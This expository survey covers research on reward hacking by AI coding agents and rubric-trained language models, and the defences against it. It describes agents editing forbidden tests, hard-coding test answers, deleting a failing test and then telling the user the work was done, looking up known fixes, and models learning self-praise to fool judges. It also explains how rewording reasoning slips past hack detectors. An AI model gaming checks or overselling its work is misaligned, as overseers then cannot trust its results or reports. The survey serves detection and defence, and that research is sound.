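A pass on an ordinary benchmark could come from good work or from a trick, and telling them apart takes a close reading. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so the correct score is zero.

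The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, such as requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the instructions imply 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so that f(2) must equal both 4 and 5. To confirm that the new tests were impossible, they ran them on the original human fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task that either could pass. This left 349 tasks based on SWE-bench. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, for which they had no standard solutions to check against.

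GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, where a single test expects a wrong answer, and 54% of the conflicting ones, where two tests demand different answers to the same question. The lower figure is more informative because an agent could honestly suppose that a single wrong test reflects what the user really wants, but it couldn't suppose this about two tests that contradict each other.

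Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second one. GPT-5 also created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so every comparison with it succeeded. Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used all four methods.

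Small changes in the setup had large effects on cheating. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report bad tests. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for human help brought the rate down to 9%. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised cheating from 33% to 38% on average, but also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

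These rates describe how 2025 models behaved on tasks that had no honest solution. Ordinary tasks usually have one, so a developer can't use the rates to estimate what share of passing code is fake. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) comes closer to normal conditions by planting known shortcuts, such as a hidden solution file, in 89 tasks that agents can also solve properly. It can detect only the planted shortcuts.

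The best evidence about real work comes from recorded sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. The sessions came from Transluce's staff and SWE-chat, a public dataset. An AI judge looked for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and marked cases as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences.

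In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user, with a green tick, that the tests were converted.

The judge flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, or roughly 86 of 4,788, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own. Zhang designed the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some. The two rates are far apart, and the users, tasks and models all differed, so neither figure should be quoted as the rate for coding agents in general. Overselling is also different from gaming tests, since an agent can pass every test honestly and still exaggerate what it has done. But the two can occur together, as they did here, because deleting a failing test makes both the test results and the summary look better.

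### Tests the agent cannot see

Hiding the tests stops an agent from editing them or copying answers from them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on their impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. The agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because programmers rely partly on tests to work out what the code should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognises them.

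A developer can get some of both benefits by showing the agent one set of tests and keeping another back. Zhao and colleagues did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined features as real users would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. They then calculated

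gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was still about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the developer organised the search for a solution. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. One agent that was asked to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and often widened it in the worst runs.

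Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, another name for gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that such a gap is not enough to show hacking, because an honest attempt can also have bugs that only the hidden tests catch. Weaker models had larger gaps in the SpecBench results, which suggests that some of the gap came from unfinished or mistaken work. The cause matters a lot to a developer deciding how to retrain the agent, but little to one deciding whether to trust the visible score.

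Hidden tests don't stop an agent from looking up the answer. Researchers at the coding-tool company Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had found the known fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history. With both sources blocked, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

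Looked-up repairs accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but closing the routes lowered it by only 14, so the model could probably have solved around three quarters of those tasks by itself. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Comparing the models with open access would therefore have overstated their abilities by different amounts.

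People also leak answers. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed one company's agent from its leaderboard because the agent's program file contained encrypted solutions.

Hiding tests also gives less protection once an agent is trained to pass them. If the key-value store's hidden tests had used the same predictable values as the visible ones, training would have rewarded the program that stored nothing, even though the agent never saw those tests. Best-of-n selection on the hidden score has the same effect, so a developer who uses it needs a fresh set of tests to measure the chosen solution's quality.

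Developers can try to find a test suite's flaws before they are exploited. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent attacks a test suite and another repairs it. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, repairs cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Those tasks are much more varied, so a repair that works for one may be useless for the next.

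### Cheap detectors of hollow solutions

Another defence is to look at how the agent reached its result. The key-value store is a hollow solution, which passes the tests without doing the work. An AI judge can often spot one by reading the record of the agent's run, but using a large model to read every record is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller model (14 million parameters) to do the same job on a laptop.

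Belenky and colleagues took their data from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,632 runs in which agents exploited the tests of 331 tasks, along with 2,352 honest successes. The agents had been told to look for exploits. Hollow solutions were a common type, with 2,243 runs. Bercovich and colleagues also made versions of the runs in which another model rewrote the agents' messages to remove mentions of that instruction. Belenky and colleagues used these versions but discarded about a third because traces of the instruction remained.

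The detector turns each run into a list of 128 numbers, which acts as a position on a sphere of radius 1. Every run has three yes-or-no labels, recording whether it passed the tests, whether it was a hack and whether the agent had been told to hack. Training moves the positions until the distance between any two runs is close to

2 × (number of labels that differ) ÷ 3.

A hack and an ordinary honest success differ in two labels, so training pushes them about 1.33 apart. Two hacks should end up at the same position. A simple formula converts a run's position into a probability that it is a hack.

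The researchers tested the detector on 690 runs from tasks that were not in its training data. They report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5. They also report how many hacks it catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

| Text given to the detector | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
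| Full run, including the agent's reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Commands and their output only | 0.621 | 9% |
| Commands and output only, after retraining on such runs | 0.763 | 23% |

Belenky and colleagues compared the detector directly with GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, on a smaller set of 442 runs. The detector caught 91% of hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Based on list prices and electricity use, they estimate that the judge costs about a cent per run and the detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent, though they say the judge could cost anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as the detector.

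If hacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs are hacks. The detector would catch about 17 of them and also flag 49 honest runs, so only about one flag in four would be right. That is good enough for deciding which runs a person should read, but not for rejecting work automatically.

The table points to a more serious weakness, which is that the detector relies heavily on what the agent writes about its work and much less on what it does. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the detector had caught, but kept every command the same, the detector missed seven. Its good results may also be partly due to the data. Only the hacks had been through the earlier rewriting, so the detector may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. That would explain why it did much worse when the agent's text was removed. The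 large judge depends less on the text. In the tests by Bercovich and colleagues, its AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 when the reasoning was removed.

The detector would be useful as a one-time filter but a poor training target. If 20% of passing runs were hacks and the developer kept only the runs the detector did not flag, hacks would make up about 4% of what remained. But the remaining hacks would all be of a kind that the detector misses, and training on them would make that kind more common. Rewarding the agent directly for a low hack score would be even riskier, because the agent could lower the score by changing only how it describes its work.

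Belenky and colleagues did not test this, but a small experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows that part of the problem can occur. The experiment used a 135-million-parameter language model trained on six toy tasks, with a monitor that could detect a trick in some situations but not others. Penalising the detected cases did not stop the model from using the trick where the monitor missed it. The researchers had adjusted the tasks until this happened, so the result does not show how often penalties would fail in this way with a real coding agent.

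## AI judges and rubrics used as training rewards

Developers can use a rubric to assess qualities that no test suite can check, such as whether medical advice is sound or whether an account of a research field misses something important. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and an AI judge marks each one as met or unmet. The marks serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A rubric makes the developer's idea of quality explicit, but the score is still a proxy, and the model can learn to exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's gaps.

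### From rubric to reward

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The rubric for that question might have three criteria:

- The answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
- The answer suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3).
- The answer recommends taking both drugs (weight −2, because this is a fault).

The model in training writes a group of answers, often 16. The judge reads each answer alongside the rubric and marks every criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows, ignoring the minus signs on the weights:

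reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

An answer that warns about bleeding, doesn't mention a doctor and doesn't recommend the combination scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

The training algorithm then compares answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the results are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The model doesn't see the rubric during this process, so it learns about the criteria only through the scores.

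### How training raises the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the judge's verdict as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error, which tends to average out over many answers. Bias is a systematic preference for something that doesn't make the answer better, such as length or a confident tone.

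A judge's bias affects training only when it favours some answers over others, because subtracting the group's average score removes any amount added equally to every answer. Suppose two answers both deserve 0.6, but one ends by declaring that it meets every requirement, and the judge gives it 0.7. The update makes that declaration more likely, and since it would fit almost any answer, it can spread to other questions. Early in training, the model can often improve true quality as well, but once the easy improvements run out, bias may be the only part of the score that keeps rising.

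Nobody can observe the terms separately with an ordinary judge, so Wang and colleagues planted a bias of known size. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was there. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.5 from the first judge as a success. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

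The planted preferences were for specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The model learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight runs. The total reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell.

| Training data | Planted preference | Step when hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
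| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The first four rows use IFBench, another test of instruction following, and the rest use HealthBench. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Two of the hacked medical models still scored slightly higher after training than before, so they would not count as hacked under the looser definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

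On each dataset, hacking began sooner when the planted feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. In those cases, the reward for quality also reinforced the feature. This pattern is based on only three runs per dataset. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, so a long period without visible hacking is little reassurance.

Optimising a prompt can also exploit a judge. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) includes a word puzzle in which the user asked the model to criticise its own solution. An AI grader read both the solution and the criticism, so the model could raise its score by leaving the criticism out. Across the paper's tasks, optimising the prompt generally raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward, although Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits in these runs. Deleting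 the instructions that encouraged exploits raised the true reward again.

### A judge that misapplies a good rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors judges make when no bias has been planted in them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any disagreement came from how the judges applied them.

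The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge marked unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
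| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because some new credits would be wrong even without hacking. Looking only at new credits selects for random mistakes in the answer's favour, as in the regressional mechanism. The runs with the stronger judge involved the same selection, but their rates did not rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise when trained on medical questions with the cheap judge.

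Training with the weaker judge still helped for a while. On medical questions, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores give 19%.) With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316 at step 450.

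The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the exact claim. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A lenient judge might accept an answer that only says blood volume goes up. The cheap judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

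### A rubric that leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

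| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria met rose from 26% to 60%.

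As answers met more of the criteria that reward content, they contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors came mainly from the larger number of claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by retraining the model with more weight on avoiding faults.

The researchers also gave instructions to the judges without a rubric, telling them to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Many users would agree with that ranking, but the comparison is partly between two sets of criteria, and the set given to these judges was designed to catch long, inaccurate answers.

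When the stronger judge replaced the cheap one, the overall rating still fell, but by about 1 point instead of 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric shown, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the two probabilities converge, the model is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training with a cheap judge. But the measure is based on answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot detect problems the rubric leaves out. Under the stronger judge, it kept improving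 until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

Wang and colleagues tried an AI agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It found the start of hacking in all six hacked runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Each run had a single planted bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mixture of biases in an ordinary judge.

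### A stress test for generated rubrics

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether such rubrics reward an answer for honestly saying that a question can't be settled. They built 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question the documents cannot answer. Each task also has a certificate, hidden from the rubric's author, that lists which claims the evidence permits.

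One task asks for a single, definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, but a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence provided no such figure scored 36.

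In the full test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. A rubric failed if the exploiting answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, acting as a checker, found that the exploiting answer violated the certificate. On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three rubric writers had already failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%.

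Rubrics based on the certificates failed on none of the 45 hard tasks. This shows that a rubric can block these attacks if its author knows what the evidence supports. The result is a weak estimate of how safe such rubrics are, because the checker used the same certificates and zero failures in 45 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. The failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, without correcting for the three comparisons.

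This is a tougher test than a fixed list of tricks because the attacker adapts to each rubric. The attacker can read the rubric, which a model in training normally can't, but it makes only one attempt, while a model in training makes thousands.

### Repairing the rubric

One proposed fix, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), hides a new random share of the rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

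The method makes narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its group because of a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads because of six criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 3. But the first is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second is usually between 2 and 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore produces a noisier training signal than a broad improvement. The trick still earns the same reward on average, so by this argument the method should slow hacking but not eliminate it. The researchers offer this argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

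Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold measure. Without dropout, which hides some of the rubric's criteria during training, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Its gold score on science questions fell by more than 21 points from a peak of 67.5%. Hiding about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

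Most of that gain comes from a slower decline. The peak on medical questions was almost the same with dropout (31.5%), and on science questions it was 2.3 points higher. Keeping the best checkpoint from the ordinary science run would have given a score of 67.5%, compared with 57.4% late in training with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires a gold judge, which here cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but the researchers needed it only every 20 steps.

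The medical gains may also be chance, since nearly every result comes from a single training run. Only the 4-billion-parameter model's medical result was repeated. Its first run with half the criteria hidden scored 26.2%, three points above the run with none hidden, but the second scored 23.1%, about the same as that run.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout hides similar criteria together, so the whole requirement is hidden half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model and is based on only the later run of each method. Averaged over both runs, the gain is less than one point.

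Dropout cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that tries to find such faults before training begins. An AI attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and another AI judge confirms the defect, a repair agent rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

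For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. Adding a check for the location would fix this.

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a full bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew in length, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

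The evidence from training is weaker. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, but some margins were tiny. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 42.4% with these rubrics and 42.2% with the best rival method. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and RubricArmor describes its evidence on reward hacking as indirect. It reports results after training but does not show how proxy and gold scores changed during it. The same model served as attacker, defect judge and repairer, so a defect it cannot recognise would survive every round.

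A third approach uses real outcomes to improve the rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* presents RubricForge, which starts with a general rubric and a set of agent runs known to have succeeded or failed. A judge marks the runs, and a language model reads the cases the judge got wrong and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The final rubric is the version under which the judge's marks best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs.

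On a customer-service benchmark, the general rubric passed 9 of 52 failed runs and RubricForge's passed 6, a third fewer, although the paper's abstract describes the reduction as roughly half. In one of the three extra failures that RubricForge's rubric caught, the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through when the booking system had rejected the payment. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

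RubricForge has the most trustworthy gold measure of the three repairs, because the benchmark checks the state of the database or the item bought. But its 7-billion-parameter judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful customer-service runs with either rubric, and its AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The researchers used the rubric only to measure finished runs, so they did not test whether it would remain reliable as a training reward.

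### When the gold measure is another AI judge

Most of the gold measures in these experiments, apart from RubricForge's, are AI judges, usually stronger than the one used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of judges against medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80.2 on medical answers and 80.1 on science answers, so by this test the panel was no more accurate than the judge it was supposed to check. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker one, scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the panel is better evidence against it than against GPT-OSS-120B.

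The choice of AI judge can more than double the measured failure rate. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the exploiting answers, their scores and the certificates the same, and changed only the model that checked for certificate violations. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

Yang, Guo and colleagues have a reply to this worry. They rely on the direction of the curves during training and not on the size of the gap between them. Over any stretch of training,

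change in gold score = change in true quality + change in the gold judge's bias.

If the bias is fixed, the last term is zero. If a gold judge always scores 10 points too low, its whole curve shifts down by 10 points but still rises and falls with quality. A fixed bias therefore cannot make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises.

The reply fails if the bias depends on the kind of output. Suppose true quality stays at 60 throughout training, but the share of answers in a long, heavily formatted style grows from 10% to 90%. The training judge scores that style 10 points too high, and the gold judge scores it 10 points too low. The training judge's average then rises from 61 to 69, while the gold judge's falls from 59 to 51. The curves diverge as they would under reward hacking, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

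The opposite error, missing a real decline, is also possible. If both judges overrate the style by 10 points and true quality falls from 60 to 55, both average scores rise from 61 to 64. The curves don't diverge, and the developer sees steady improvement.

Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their conclusions would not hold if there were a bias of this kind. Training also makes such a bias more likely to matter, because it changes the style of the answers so much. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training made medical answers 2.8 times as long with the stronger judge and 4.1 times as long with the cheap one.

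For bias alone to explain the fall in the gold judge's score when the share of answers in some style rises by 80 percentage points, the judge must underrate that style by the fall divided by 0.8. The medical decline of about 3 points would need a bias of less than 4 points, which is easy to imagine. The science decline of 21.5 points would need a bias of about 27 points. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A real loss of quality is the more plausible explanation for the science decline.

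Wang and colleagues' results include a likely case of the opposite error. Training on VerInstruct with a planted bias toward self-praise cut the model's IFBench score to 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

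The expert grades that Mahmoud and colleagues used were for answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so they cannot show whether the panel stays equally accurate on the much longer answers that rubric training produces. Human experts could settle this by grading answers from several points in the same training run.

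## Asking whether two outputs come from the same source

A developer who checks one AI judge with another can miss any preference that the two share. To avoid this, Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two outputs could come from the same source, such as the same news article or scientific paper, instead of asking which is better. The model, which they call a critic, needs no correct answer to compare with, only a second output on the same task.

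Suppose two agents summarise a report about a flood. If both read it carefully, both summaries will probably name the river, the town and the number of homes affected, and a critic can easily tell that they came from the same report. If one agent writes only that bad weather caused disruption, the critic has little evidence for matching the summaries. Robertson and Koyejo turn the critic's success at matching into a score called TVD-MI (total variation distance mutual information).

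### Measuring what two texts share

Mutual information is how much you learn about one text from knowing another. You calculate it by comparing real pairs, which are two outputs about the same source, with shuffled pairs, which are two outputs about independently picked sources. If real pairs look just like shuffled ones, the texts share no information.

Total variation distance measures how much the two kinds of pair differ. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a real pair consists of the texts x and y, and let p(x) and p(y) be the probabilities of each text on its own. A shuffled pair then has probability p(x) × p(y), and

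TVD-MI = ½ × sum over all pairs of |p(x, y) − p(x) × p(y)|.

Suppose a news site runs only two stories, a flood and an election, equally often. Two agents each write a correct one-word summary of the same story. Half of the real pairs are "flood, flood" and half are "election, election". Among shuffled pairs, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. The real and shuffled probabilities differ by 0.25 for each combination, and TVD-MI is half the sum of these differences, or 0.5. With 100 equally common stories it would be 0.99, and it cannot exceed 1.

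Claude Shannon's mutual information, the better-known version, has no such ceiling. It is the KL divergence between real and shuffled pairs, the same measure Gao and colleagues used to track how far a model had moved from its starting point. It is log 2 (about 0.69) in the example and log 100 (about 4.6) with 100 stories.

Robertson and Koyejo prefer the bounded version partly because of a theorem about what a sample can establish. Suppose an estimator assumes nothing about the texts and must give a lower bound that is correct at least 95% of the time. From N real pairs, it can certify more than log(40N²) of Shannon's mutual information in at most about one sample in ten. Certifying a value of 20 would take about 3,500 pairs, and certifying 40 would take about 77 million. For total variation, the corresponding limit is so close to 1 that it has little practical effect. The theorem is a good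 reason to distrust very large Shannon estimates, but it doesn't show that agents will be unable to game a score based on total variation.

### Why rewording should not help

The argument for resistance to gaming rests on the data-processing inequality. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, state it for text metrics as follows. If an agent makes a new output X′ from an old output X, with no further access to the other agent's text Y or to the source behind it, then

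mutual information between X′ and Y ≤ mutual information between X and Y.

Anyone who could tell real pairs from shuffled ones using the reworked text could do at least as well with the original, because they could rework it themselves first. In the news example, suppose one agent swaps its answer for the wrong story 20% of the time. The four probabilities for real pairs become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and TVD-MI falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

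An agent can rework a summary by making its tone more confident, adding polite filler or declaring that it meets every requirement. These changes can fool a judge that rates quality. However, the data processing inequality implies that they can't raise the summary's true mutual information with another agent's output, and they are likely to lower it if they blur or remove facts.

The guarantee applies to the true mutual information, but a developer sees only an estimate of it. An edit such as moving the names to the top could raise the estimate by making the same information easier for the critic to detect. Xu and colleagues show that if the expected score is always within ε of the true mutual information, an edit can raise that score by at most 2ε. This bound requires the error to stay within ε on the edited texts too, including any unlike those the critic normally scores, and nobody can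 check that in advance for every possible edit.

### From the critic's answers to a score

Nobody can list the probabilities of every possible text, so Robertson and Koyejo estimate TVD-MI from the critic's answers. The true positive rate is the share of real pairs that the critic recognises as real. The true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it recognises as shuffled. The score is

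true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The false positive rate, the share of shuffled pairs that the critic wrongly accepts, is 1 minus the true negative rate. The score is therefore the probability that the critic accepts a real pair minus the probability that it accepts a shuffled one. This equals the sum of p(x, y) − p(x) × p(y) over all the pairs that the critic accepts, which is largest when the critic accepts exactly the pairs for which the difference is positive. Because p(x, y) and p(x) × p(y) each sum to 1 over all pairs, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference, which is TVD-MI. A perfect critic reaches this value in expectation and no critic can exceed it, so the expected score is a lower bound on TVD-MI.

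Suppose the critic correctly labels 90 of 100 real pairs and 85 of 100 shuffled pairs. The score is 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. If the agents start writing vaguer outputs and the critic recognises only 60 of the real pairs, the score drops to 0.45. A critic that calls every pair real scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With samples of this size, the score of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same critic, because a better critic would give the same outputs a higher score. The choice of critic had less effect on how the agents ranked. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) replaced GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the two rankings correlated at 0.87.

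Each judgement takes one call to a cheap model, but comparing every output with every other takes 870 judgements per task when there are 30 agents. Robertson found that, on medical summaries, about a third of the scores gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.97.

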